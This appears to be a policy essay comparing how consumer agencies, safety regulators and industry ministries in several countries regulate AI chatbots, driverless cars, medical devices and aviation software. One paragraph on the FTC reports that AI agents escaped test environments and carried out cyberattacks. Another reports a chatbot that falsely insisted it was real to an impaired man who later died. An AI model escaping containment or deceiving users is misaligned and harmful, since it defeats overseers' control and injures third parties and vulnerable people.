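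In June 2026 Ferguson told MLex (2026) that he wanted to understand the market before bringing cases, and that the study would show what consumers expect of chatbots. The FTC could then judge whether companies' claims about their chatbots were false. This reasoning is typical of a consumer agency. The worry is that a chatbot may harm a lonely teenager, but a deception case depends on whether the company described the chatbot accurately. A company could build a chatbot that fosters dependence without misleading anyone, and the FTC would then have to prove unfairness.

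Ferguson expected to publish the report in 2027. Such studies usually take about five years, and he had picked only seven firms so that the report would come out before the industry changed. One of the seven has already gone bankrupt. In October 2026, 40 state attorneys general intervened over who could buy Character.AI's stored conversations and asked that any buyer honour users' opt-outs (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*). About 2.1 million of Character.AI's American accounts belonged to people who had said they were under 18. The following month, the Consumer Federation of America warned that advertising firms and data brokers could exploit the chats (Rijo, 2026, *What the therapist bot heard*).

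The FTC has moved faster on a different problem. In the summer of 2026 it opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers after AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of more than 50 pages each. These covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The marketing materials matter because the owners of a hacked website may never have been the developer's customers, but the materials could show that the developer promised its actual customers more safety than it delivered.

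State attorneys general, who enforce their states' consumer laws, have been more willing to sue. A group of them sued OpenAI on the same day, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors. If the court agreed, the lawsuit would impose something close to pre-approval on one company.

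### China's market regulator and the Xiaomi recall

China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) polices advertising, as the FTC does, but it also handles defective products. The government created it in 2018 by merging its agencies for commerce, product quality, and food and drugs. In the United States, the vehicle safety regulator oversees recalls of defective cars.

SAMR's measures on assisted driving cover both advertising and product defects. A February 2025 notice from SAMR and the industry ministry forbids car makers to exaggerate what their driver assistance can do. A further draft in August would have barred names and advertisements that suggest an L2 system drives the car by itself. Since November 2020, makers have also had to file with SAMR a description of the software updates they send to cars already sold. Filing is weaker than pre-approval because SAMR does not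 have to approve the update, but it makes it harder for a maker to repair a dangerous fault quietly and call the repair an improvement. If an update fixes a defect, the maker must treat it as a recall.

On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 with its highway assistance switched on approached roadworks in Anhui province at 116 kilometres an hour. The system warned of an obstacle and the driver took over, but within seconds the car hit a concrete barrier, and the three people inside died. On 19 September SAMR announced that Xiaomi would recall 116,887 standard SU7s because the assistance system might fail to recognise, warn of or handle extreme situations adequately. Xiaomi would fix this with a free software update.

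Chinese courts hold the driver responsible when only Level 2 driver assistance is on. SAMR nevertheless treated Xiaomi's software as defective, regardless of what the company's advertisements had promised or who was to blame for a crash. An earlier recall was closer to a consumer agency's usual concerns, because the defect lay partly in what drivers wrongly believed about the system. In January 2024, Tesla recalled about 1.6 million cars in China because drivers might misuse its Autosteer function, and the remedy was an update with more warnings.

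| Problem with an assisted-driving system | What an agency with only the FTC's ban can do | What SAMR can do |
|---|---|---|
| The advertisement promises that the car drives itself | Bring a deception case | Fine the maker for false advertising |
| The maker hides a known fault | Bring a deception case over the omission | Order a recall and fine the maker |
| The advertising is honest, but the software misses barriers | Try to prove unfairness | Order a recall |
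| The car injures a cyclist who bought nothing | Very little, unless it can prove unfairness | Order a recall if a defect was the cause |

The fines also differ. When officials cannot establish how much a false advertisement cost, the usual maximum fine is 1 million yuan. A maker that conceals a defect or refuses a recall faces a fine of 1% to 10% of the value of the defective cars. The standard SU7 sold for about 215,900 yuan, so the recalled cars were worth about 25 billion yuan. If Xiaomi had hidden the fault, it could have been fined between 250 million and 2.5 billion yuan.

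SAMR's habits don't fully explain these tools, because SAMR shares the tools with the industry ministry and a separate regulation provides for recalls. Still, the comparison suggests that a government that puts a consumer agency in charge of AI products should check whether the agency can order repairs. Without that power, the agency will probably treat design faults as advertising problems.

### Warnings in Italy and Chile

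Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case in June 2025 against DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a popular chatbot. It alleged that DeepSeek had not warned users clearly and immediately enough that the chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek made binding commitments to give more prominent warnings, in Italian. Breaking those commitments could cost the company up to €10 million.

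The FTC takes a similar approach. Under its proposed policy statement, ordinary invented answers would not break the law by themselves, but overstating how rarely they occur could (Spencer Fane, 2026). Both agencies regulate what users believe about a chatbot's errors rather than the errors themselves. This is reasonable for someone who wants a recipe and can check it, but it does less to protect people who are too ill or too young to heed a warning, or people defamed by a false answer given to another user.

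Chile's consumer agency, SERNAC, obtained a simpler disclosure without bringing a case. It recommended that chatbots tell customers they are talking to AI, and chatbots began to do so. A recommendation can work when companies lose almost nothing by following it, but it would be much less likely to persuade them to give up a feature that keeps people talking to the chatbot.

Disclosure does not always protect the user either. In February 2026, two US senators wrote to the FTC about the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man who had suffered a stroke. He was fatally injured while travelling to meet a chatbot that had repeatedly assured him it was real and had given him an address (Scott and Gillibrand (2026), in *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*). Reuters reported in 2025 that the chat opened with a notice that AI wrote the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the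 screen. A rule that requires only a notice would not have covered the chatbot's later false claims to be real.

### Does case-by-case law leave companies guessing?

Critics of a broad ban object that companies cannot know in advance what it forbids. *Dual Governance* (Ghosh and Lakshmi, 2023) observes that companies interpret vague rules differently, and that the cost of legal and compliance teams favours large incumbents. But it also notes that American regulation is so slow that the technology has often changed by the time a law passes. *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability* (Sharma and Rozenshtein, 2024) sees enforcement cases as a way round this delay, since an agency can apply an old law to a product the law's drafters never imagined, and each published decision guides other companies.

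The objection doesn't hold for the robot lawyer and the money-making schemes, because nobody needed a detailed rule to know not to sell a product that doesn't work. It does hold for Rytr, because a company with a similar tool would have received opposite answers in December 2024 and December 2025. Sharma and Rozenshtein had warned that a new administration could disrupt an agency's approach like this. Written rules change too, but repealing one takes longer and requires the agency to hear from everyone affected.

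The FTC's proposed statement on steering may be the vaguest example. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects that it would let the agency decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that its vagueness would let officials put improper pressure on developers. Every choice of training data steers a model's answers, and a company cannot easily tell which choices an official would later call ideological.

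Cases are faster than written rules for only some harms. Italy obtained commitments from DeepSeek in about seven months, without a new law. But the FTC's order over Rite Aid's use of facial recognition, which began in 2012, came in 2023, three years after the company had stopped. Written rules have been faster for companion chatbots. The FTC began its study of them three months before China's internet regulator published its draft measures. Those measures have been in force since July 2026, and at least seven American states have enacted restrictions, but the FTC has not yet published its report.

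Part of the delay is inherent in banning conduct. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that prohibitions concern what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". A consumer agency can shorten the wait by turning its repeated cases into a written rule, as the FTC did with fake reviews. Facial recognition in shops would be a natural candidate, since the failures alleged against Rite Aid (no testing, poor images, no monitoring, untrained staff) already suggest what a rule should cover. A rule on companion chatbots would be harder to write because the FTC has not yet brought the cases it would learn from.

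## Judging AI rules written by safety regulators

Safety regulators are held responsible when products hurt people, even if nobody broke a traffic rule or lied to a customer. They share this mission but write different rules for AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines software that reads brain scans before a hospital can buy it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) lets a company put driving software on public roads without its approval, and acts if the software turns out to be dangerous. American and European aviation authorities examine both the product and how engineers built it.

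Each agency extended a procedure it had used for decades to cover AI. The procedures differ most clearly when a maker changes its model, because officials used to fixed products must then decide whether the new version still counts as the one they examined.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

American law treats most software that diagnoses disease or guides treatment as a medical device, and the maker has to satisfy the FDA before selling it. More than nine in ten AI devices go through a shorter process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often with tests on stored scans instead of a new clinical trial. By July 2025 the FDA's public list included more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, about three quarters of them in radiology.

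The law also requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. That suited infusion pumps, whose designs change slowly, but the maker of an AI model would have to choose between leaving it out of date and filing a new submission every few months. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA authorises the plan together with the device. In 2020 the agency accepted such a plan for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress wrote the plans into law in December 2022. The FDA published final guidance for AI devices two years later and reissued it in August 2025.

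In a hypothetical example, a program flags suspected bleeding on head scans. The FDA has reviewed it for use with two manufacturers' scanners, on which it finds 92% of bleeds. Its developer expects hospitals that use a third manufacturer's scanners to want it too.

The maker first states that it will retrain the program to work on the third make of scanner and that the program's purpose will stay the same. It then writes a protocol that covers where the new scans will come from, who will label them, how engineers will retrain the model and what result permits a release. The maker promises to test each new version on 400 confirmed bleeds from hospitals that supplied no training data. It may release the version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is at least 88% and performance on the old scanners falls by no more than one percentage point. Finally, the maker assesses the benefits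 of the change and its risks, such as more missed bleeds on the old scanners, and explains how the tests would catch those risks. The FDA reviews all of this and can insist on a stricter threshold.

A year later, the first retrained version finds 372 of the 400 bleeds on the new scanners (93%, with a lower limit of about 90.5%). But on the old scanners it finds only 89% of bleeds, down from 92%, so the maker cannot release it. The maker tests a second version on fresh scans, so that it cannot pass through repeated attempts at the same test. This version finds 364 of 400 bleeds, with a lower limit of about 88.2%, and again finds 92% on the old scanners. The maker releases it without another submission, tells hospitals what has changed and keeps the records for FDA inspectors. If the maker later wants the program to detect skull fractures, it needs a new submission, because the plan doesn't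 cover that purpose.

The maker bears the burden of proof throughout, and the FDA exercises its judgement once, at the start. The weakness is that the FDA approves the test without seeing the result. A maker could follow the protocol exactly and still release a worse product if the hospitals that supplied the test scans were unlike those that bought the software. Congress does require a competitor that claims equivalence to compare its device with the version the FDA authorised, so a chain of products cannot drift ever further from anything the agency examined.

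Review before sale does not remove the need for recalls. Makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices authorised by the FDA, according to a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum*. About 43% of the recall events came within a year of authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had reached the market without clinical validation, which suggests that the shorter route to authorisation is partly to blame.

### Crash reports and recalls at NHTSA

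American car makers certify their own vehicles under a system Congress set up in 1966. Federal standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but not how well software drives. A company can therefore put driverless software in a car with an ordinary steering wheel and pedals, as Waymo does, without showing NHTSA anything beforehand, though states such as California may require a permit.

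NHTSA's main power over the software applies after a car is sold. A maker must recall a car with a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk. If the maker refuses, NHTSA has to prove the defect, whereas an unconvinced FDA reviewer can keep a product off the market. In his July 2026 *SAE ATS Keynote*, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison called the agency "the cop on the beat", a phrase the Federal Trade Commission had used about itself three months earlier.

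Until June 2021, NHTSA heard about crashes of automated cars haphazardly, from the press, local police or companies that chose to report them, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). That month it issued a standing order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance, and to report serious ones within a day of learning of them. The order covers any crash in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A company therefore cannot avoid reporting a crash by having the software hand control to the driver at the last moment, a loophole that China's draft traffic law leaves open.

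An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days to report serious crashes. It stopped requiring reports of L2 crashes whose only notable consequence was that a vehicle was towed, a change that mattered most to Tesla, which had filed most of the L2 reports. It also ended the requirements that several companies report the same crash and that companies with no crashes file a monthly report saying so. NHTSA defends the cuts by saying that some types of crash had seldom led to follow-up, and says most crashes that were reportable before still are.

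From June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. By July 2026, NHTSA's follow-up under the amended order had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The crash counts cannot show which kind of system is safer, because NHTSA does not collect the miles each one drove under the order, but they help the agency find patterns, which it needs to look for defects. NHTSA now plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

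The order covers only crashes, so a company doesn't have to report a robotaxi that drives through a line of cones at motorway speed and hits nothing. This gap matters because construction zones led to one of the largest robotaxi recalls so far. In June 2026, Waymo recalled almost 3,900 vehicles (Hawkins, 2026, *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis*). Its cars had driven through construction zones at speed, and Waymo also suspended its freeway service (Claims Journal, 2026, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*).

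California's freeway ban in November followed another failure at a construction closure, which may have had a different cause. But in a recall, the maker chooses the repair and releases it without NHTSA's approval, so the agency usually learns that a repair was inadequate the same way it learned of the defect.

NHTSA sometimes acts without waiting for crash statistics. On 8 July 2026 Morrison wrote an open letter to developers about driverless cars that got in the way of police and other emergency workers. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the letter as use of the agency's "bully pulpit" alongside its enforcement powers. Morrison later reported that developers had responded with plans and, in one case, a recall. Cities wanted firmer expectations. In *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026), NACTO, an association of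 city transport departments, complained that emergency crews could not move the cars quickly and asked NHTSA to set out what it expects of the remote staff who assist the cars.

NHTSA is rewriting its guidance on safe development and deployment for the first time since 2017, one chapter at a time, with a comment period of at least a year (*Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment*). The guidance will be voluntary, so a developer can ignore it without breaking a rule, although doing so might look bad in a later defect investigation.

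### When NHTSA reviews a car before sale

NHTSA does examine some driverless cars in advance, but mainly because they don't meet standards written for cars with a human driver, rather than to judge how well they drive. Amazon's Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, so it cannot meet those standards. Zoox certified in 2022 that it did, and NHTSA investigated. In August 2025 the agency gave Zoox an exemption for demonstrations and closed the investigation, on condition that the company remove or cover any statement that the car met the standards, The American Bazaar reported.

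A second exemption, in July 2026, let Zoox operate commercially. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on wipers, mirrors, brakes and crash protection. NHTSA (2026) granted it because Zoox had shown that its car was at least as safe overall as one that met the standards. The exemption lasts two years and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year (NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*).

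In these cases the maker bears the burden of proof, much as it would at the FDA. NHTSA has also had to develop its own way of handling software that changes. In the past it rarely attached conditions to an exemption, and those conditions stayed fixed for the life of the vehicle. Officials found this impractical for a service that might start with a few slow cars in one district and later cover a whole city at higher speeds. They now issue an "operational authorisation" with conditions that match what the system can currently do. The maker can ask for broader conditions as the system improves, and NHTSA can change them if a safety problem appears.

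Under the FDA's change control plan, the maker names its future changes in advance and can make them without returning to the agency if the tests succeed. NHTSA's operational authorisation does not require the maker to predict anything, but the maker has to return to the agency before it expands. The FDA's method suits a company that knows what it will do next year and can measure whether it worked. NHTSA's is better when nobody knows how the service will develop, though it depends on officials answering quickly.

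The exemption may not last long as a form of review. NHTSA is changing the standards that made it necessary:

| Date of proposal in 2026 | What would change for cars without manual controls |
|---|---|
| March | No display of the selected gear, and no windscreen wipers or defrosters built to a human driver's needs |
| April | The tyre and loading label need not be by a driver's door |
| June | No hand- or foot-operated brake control |
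| October | New lighting requirements, including cyan lights for automated driving |

Popa (2026), in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles*, explains that the car would still have to stop within a set distance, so the proposal does not weaken the brake standard, though it is easy to misread that way. Morrison argues that a pedal is useless in a car no human will ever drive, and that a passenger might press it by mistake. That seems right, and the same reasoning applies to wipers and mirrors.

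Critics have focused on who benefits from the changes. Hawkins notes that Tesla had not applied for an exemption for its Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, although the old rules would require one. In *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*, Carter (2026) argues that the lighting proposal favors Tesla because no other company has a car without a steering wheel. Zoox also has such a car, so the claim of special treatment is overstated, but Tesla clearly gains if it can skip the application.

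A more serious worry is that the equipment standards may change before there is any standard for driving ability. NHTSA expects that individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once the new equipment standards are complete, but an exemption is the federal government's only chance to set conditions on a driverless service before it starts. If the equipment standards change first, a car without a steering wheel will be able to enter service as freely as a Waymo does today.

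### A federal standard for driving

In March 2026 NHTSA announced that it would begin work on performance requirements for automated driving. The Office of Management and Budget lists the project among the government's planned regulations as RIN 2127-AM99. NHTSA intends to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a safe automated driver must be able to do, and to write objective, practicable and repeatable tests for them. It also wants measurements that predict and track safety for each competency.

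The list gave October 2026 as the date for the first formal step, an advance notice that asks for public comments before the agency proposes any text. Dates on the list are targets, so readers can follow the project by looking for its number in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Morrison told Bloomberg, in an article republished by Claims Journal, that officials aim to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A consortium run with an SAE affiliate has a budget of $5 million over three years and is supposed to deliver competency standards within its first year.

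That schedule looks ambitious. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), NHTSA asked the public how to define, assess and manage the safety of these systems, and almost six years later no standard exists. Sidley thinks rules on how the cars drive are arguably harder to write than updates to old equipment standards.

Self-certification causes much of the difficulty, because both the maker and NHTSA must be able to tell from the text what counts as passing. A suitable test might have a child-sized dummy step off the kerb 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and require the car to stop without touching it. Writing such a test is much harder for a construction zone where half the cones have blown over and a worker is waving at the traffic. If the tests are few and exact, makers can also tune the software to them. A requirement to drive like a competent and attentive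 human, as in China's draft standard, avoids that problem but needs an official to decide whether a particular car meets it.

The dispute over the United Nations regulation on automated driving comes from the same difference. The United States joined China, Japan and European countries in voting for it in June 2026. It requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, submit a safety case and monitor their cars after launch. In a notice the following month, NHTSA welcomed the regulation as the first unified global framework for driverless vehicles. In his speech that month, Morrison called it "not nearly robust enough for US regulations", because American law requires objective standards and the text is closer to the European style. A European approval authority can read a safety case and reject it. Nobody at NHTSA has that job for an ordinary car, so a duty to submit a convincing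 safety case would be hard to enforce there.

The government has classified the competency project as "deregulatory", although it would be the first federal standard on how a driverless car must behave. The reason given in the list is that a uniform federal approach would replace the patchwork of state laws that developers now face. Federal vehicle standards generally override state standards on the same aspect of performance, so a new federal duty can reduce the total number of rules a company faces. The label also has a practical use, because a January 2025 presidential order tells agencies to find ten old rules to remove for each new one. The same entry records no implications for federalism, although its explanation is about state laws. The label is better evidence that NHTSA will try to displace state requirements, and that states such as California will object, than that the tests will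 be easy.

NHTSA could have chosen an approach closer to review. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, it proposed a voluntary national programme to evaluate and oversee automated vehicles (NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025)). The agency's July 2026 list of what it had done since April 2025 does not mention the programme. The statute was the same under both administrations, so the law allowed more than one approach, and the change was probably political. But NHTSA did not try to require approval of driving software under either administration, and it would probably need a new law to do so.

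### How aviation authorities certify machine learning

A regulator must approve an aircraft's design before airlines can fly it. For a failure that could destroy a large airliner, the accepted target is about one per billion flight hours. By the calculation that gave 275 million miles for driverless cars, showing with 95% confidence that a design meets this target would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. A hundred test aircraft flying day and night would need more than 3,400 years.

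Aviation authorities rely heavily on evidence about how engineers developed the software. In the most critical systems, engineers have to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and justify every piece of code by pointing to a requirement. This method doesn't work for a neural network, which may have millions of numerical weights, because no engineer can point to the ones that make it recognise a runway in fog.

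The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has kept the method but applied it to data rather than code. In November 2025 it published its first regulatory proposal on AI, with detailed specifications for trustworthy systems, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal builds on "learning assurance", which EASA had been developing since 2020 and had most recently set out in a 2024 concept paper. The applicant shows that the training data cover the conditions in which the system will operate, that engineers controlled the training process, and that the finished model still works once installed on the aircraft's computer.

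Suppose a company wants to certify a camera system that helps pilots line up with a runway. It might divide the operating conditions into four kinds of light, five kinds of weather and six kinds of runway surface, which makes 120 combinations. If it has no images of a snow-covered runway at dusk, it must collect some or accept a certificate that excludes those landings. It might also add a monitor that warns the pilots when the camera's images differ from the training images. The company must supply the evidence at every stage, and an EASA specialist who finds the data insufficient can ask for more.

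The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out a more general approach in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety. It prefers to work within existing aviation requirements, start with lower-risk uses of AI and expand gradually, and use standards developed with industry. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, have been preparing a joint standard for the development process, which could bring the two authorities' approaches closer. For now, applicants in Europe can learn more from the published text about what evidence to prepare, while American applicants have to settle more of it with FAA staff.

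The FAA distinguishes between systems that finish learning before they enter service and systems that keep learning in flight. The first kind is much easier to certify because its behaviour doesn't change after testing. EASA's concept paper likewise covers only models that engineers freeze before approval. Retraining a landing system on new images changes its design. Under ordinary aviation rules, a major change needs the authority's approval, but a company with the right organisational approval can often handle a minor one itself. Neither authority has a general equivalent of the FDA's change control plan for models.

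The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of assessing a system without knowing how it has changed. Late in development, Boeing increased how far an automatic flight control function could move the aircraft's tail, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Important FAA officials did not know about the change when they assessed the aircraft. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The function did not use machine learning, and the FAA had the legal power to stop the aircraft. The review failed because the FAA examined an earlier version and relied on Boeing to report what had changed.

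### Too slow or too late

The four arrangements differ in who has to convince whom:

| Product | Evidence before use | Burden of proof | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI medical device | Test results, usually compared with a device already on sale | The maker must convince the FDA | Release under an approved plan, or a new submission for a significant change |
| Car with ordinary controls | The maker's own certification, with nothing on driving ability | NHTSA must show a defect | The maker sends the update without asking |
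| Car that needs an exemption | Proof that it is as safe overall as a car that complies | The maker must convince NHTSA | NHTSA can revise the operating conditions |
| Aircraft system | Tests, and records of how engineers built it | The applicant must convince the authority | A major design change needs approval |

Opponents of pre-approval, including many critics of an "FDA for AI", think it takes too long. Morrison told a forum on automated vehicles that relying on "the generosity of a regulator is a poor business model" (NHTSA's *National AV Safety Forum*). His agency has admitted that it used to take too long over exemptions, partly because applicants did not know what information it wanted. Delay also harms people. By Waymo's figures, its cars avoided about 35 serious crashes. If a reviewer had kept the cars off the road throughout, those crashes would have happened and nobody would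 have blamed the reviewer for them.

The case against relying on recalls is strongest for Tesla's Autopilot, an L2 system. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. Tesla recalled about two million cars 28 months later, in December 2023, and sent them an update with more warnings for inattentive drivers. By the time NHTSA closed its investigation the following April, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to have played a part. It then opened another inquiry into whether the update worked, because crashes had continued.

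The cases differ in whether a reviewer could have anticipated the problem. A fatal crash in 2016 had already shown that drivers become inattentive when a car mostly steers itself, so a reviewer could have asked Tesla how it would keep drivers alert and refused to approve the system without a good answer. Construction zones are also an obvious test, since every city has them. It would have been much harder to predict before launch that robotaxis would block fire crews in the particular ways that emergency workers later described. For hazards like that, a longer review mostly adds delay, and good reporting from a small fleet is more useful.

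How quickly an agency can act also depends on powers unrelated to review. NHTSA can ask a court to deal with an imminent hazard, but ordinary driverless cars don't operate under an NHTSA permit that it could suspend. That is why California could order Waymo off the freeways in November and NHTSA could not simply do the same. NHTSA currently has more immediate control over Zoox, because Zoox's cars have no mirrors and so need an operational authorisation, which NHTSA can tighten.

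A draft from a car regulator of this type deserves most scrutiny on what companies must report and how quickly officials can stop a fleet. NHTSA's planned regulation on crash reports could close the gap over construction zones by also covering a short list of dangerous events that do not end in a crash, such as driving into a closed lane or past a police roadblock. The extra reports would add to the burden on companies that the 2025 amendment was meant to reduce, but a recall can come before any harm only if the agency learns of near misses.

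## Judging AI rules written by ministries that promote industry

Officials at an industry ministry spend most of their time helping companies. They fund research, arrange trials and publish growth plans, and ministers blame them when investment goes abroad. Someone who knew only this would expect the ministry's AI rules to consist of guidance, pilot projects with chosen companies, and targets for public use of the technology by a given year. They would also expect any penalties to come late or be small.

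Japan and South Korea mostly fit that description. China is harder to explain, because its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) began with pilot programs and then wrote binding safety standards that can keep a car off the market.

### Japan's L4 project

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) promotes driverless services through its RoAD to the L4 project, which it has run with the transport ministry since the 2021 financial year. The carts in Eiheiji came out of this project. METI's *Automated Driving Mobility Services Configured with a Level 4 System Start* (2023) describes an opening ceremony where the economy minister was a guest and residents took the first rides. But METI approved neither the carts nor the service. Those decisions fell under two laws that the transport ministry and the police apply.

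METI therefore tries to influence the authorities that do have the powers. In October 2023 it announced a committee to speed up L4 services, whose members would include the transport ministry, the police, the communications ministry and local governments (METI, *Launch of Level 4 System Mobility Acceleration Committee*, 2023). Companies would present their plans and schedules, and officials would discuss the obstacles and share the status of each permit. This requires few resources and probably helps an operator who would otherwise have to explain the same project to four offices.

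The committee's first subject, a robotaxi venture that Honda, General Motors and GM's subsidiary Cruise had announced the same day, shows the risk of this approach. More than two weeks earlier, on 2 October, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits five days after METI's announcement, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. METI put no Japanese passenger at risk, since the venture still needed permits from other authorities, but a ministry that chooses companies to help may commit itself before anyone has examined their cars.

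The Japanese government aimed to have driverless services in about 50 places by around the 2025 financial year, which ended in March 2026. In May 2025, the *2025 Global Guide to Autonomous Vehicles*, by the Tokyo law firm City-Yuwa, described a bus on private roads beside Haneda Airport, a public-road test in Hokkaido and a bus line in north-eastern Japan that had missed its planned start. Judging by these examples, the government still seemed far from its target.

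City-Yuwa blamed long safety reviews, narrow roads, weak profits, and snow and fog that prevent a vehicle from determining its location. The ministries' plan for two-month reviews addressed the long reviews. Officials can change their own procedures much more easily than they can make a village bus profitable. The ministries clarified what reviewers look for, shared past cases and began to move the paperwork online.

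A faster review can also help safety. In the invented example of the three agencies, halving the wait made review worthwhile even for the industry ministry. METI's pressure for speed may therefore make pre-approval easier to keep, as long as reviewers catch as many unsafe vehicles in two months as they did in 11.

None of this is strong evidence about METI's habits, because METI had no power over driving permits and so could hardly have written a driving rule with penalties.

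### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea is a better test because its Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communications technology) administers a law that allows for investigations and fines. The AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, makes the ministry responsible for both promoting and regulating the AI industry.

Companies must tell people in advance when a product uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Failing to do so carries a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000). However, the government has suspended both fines and fact-finding investigations for at least a year, until January 2027, according to *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"* (김, 2026). Enforcement in the first year has therefore mostly consisted of answering questions.

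The ministry's support desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. Of these, 212 were about the transparency duties, which include labelling AI-generated content, and 117 were about whether a system counts as high-impact.

The labelling rules show why companies are confused. The ministry's guidelines allow either a visible label or an invisible one, such as machine-readable data in the file. A company that chooses the invisible label must still tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. A small studio that uses another firm's model to make advertisements therefore gains little from the invisible label. It may also be unable to insert the label, though the model's developer could. A bill before the National Assembly would divide the labelling duty between developers and the companies that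 use their models.

In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to suspend penalties for longer. It argued that important details remained unsettled, and an AI developer quoted in its report feared having to rebuild a system if the provisional criteria changed. The complaint is fair, but it gives the ministry an awkward incentive to leave details open, since each one becomes an argument for another delay. Small companies have the most to fear from unclear rules. In a survey of 101 start-ups published in January, only 2% said they had a plan and were preparing to comply, though that was when the Act began and may not be true now.

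Suspending investigations also limits what the ministry can learn. The companies that phone a support desk are already trying to comply, so 461 enquiries contain very little information about companies that label nothing and never call.

Other decisions during the year also fit a ministry that promotes industry. Amendments that took effect in July require public bodies to consider AI products and services first when making purchases, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026). In August the government announced national AI ethics principles, with three core values and seven guidelines, but they have no legal force. It also promised sector checklists that companies would use to assess themselves (Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*). *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reported that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, praised the Act's emphasis on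 guidance over punishment as a model for other countries. AWS sells AI services in South Korea, so its approval is better evidence of the Act's burden on companies than of its protection of users.

The legislature set the low maximum fine in the Act, so the fine is not good evidence of the ministry's culture. The suspension is better evidence, because the government could have begun investigating in January 2026. Companies often need time to adjust to a new law, and regulators with other missions also allow it. But this suspension is unusual because it lasts "at least a year", so companies can argue over when it should end instead of preparing for a fixed date.

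### China's pilots and standards

MIIT began as one would expect of an industry ministry, by joining three other ministries in November 2023 to invite car makers to apply for a pilot of L3 and L4 cars on public roads. In June 2024 the ministries chose nine groups of makers and operators. According to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026), only two L3 models received conditional permission in 2025. One could drive itself in a single lane at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams in Chongqing, and the other at up to 80 km/h on certain expressways in Beijing.

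Then MIIT wrote two mandatory national standards. The standard for L2 driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the standard for L3 and L4 automated driving takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The L2 standard is largely about the driver. MIIT's draft of September 2025 required the car to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or look away, warn them, and switch the assistance off safely if they do not respond. After repeated lapses, the assistance would have to stay off for at least 30 minutes (Li 2025, *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems*). The car would also have to check at every start that the driver had completed training in the system (Ge 2025, *China Opens Draft Safety Standards for L2 Driver Assistance to Public Consultation*), and record data that could help explain a crash.

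The draft allowed makers time to adapt. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry, set out the schedule:

| | All requirements except data recording | Data recording as well |
|---|---|---|
| New models | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Models already approved | January 2028 | January 2029 |

The final text covers the same main subjects, including recording, user training and the maker's safety guarantees, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026).

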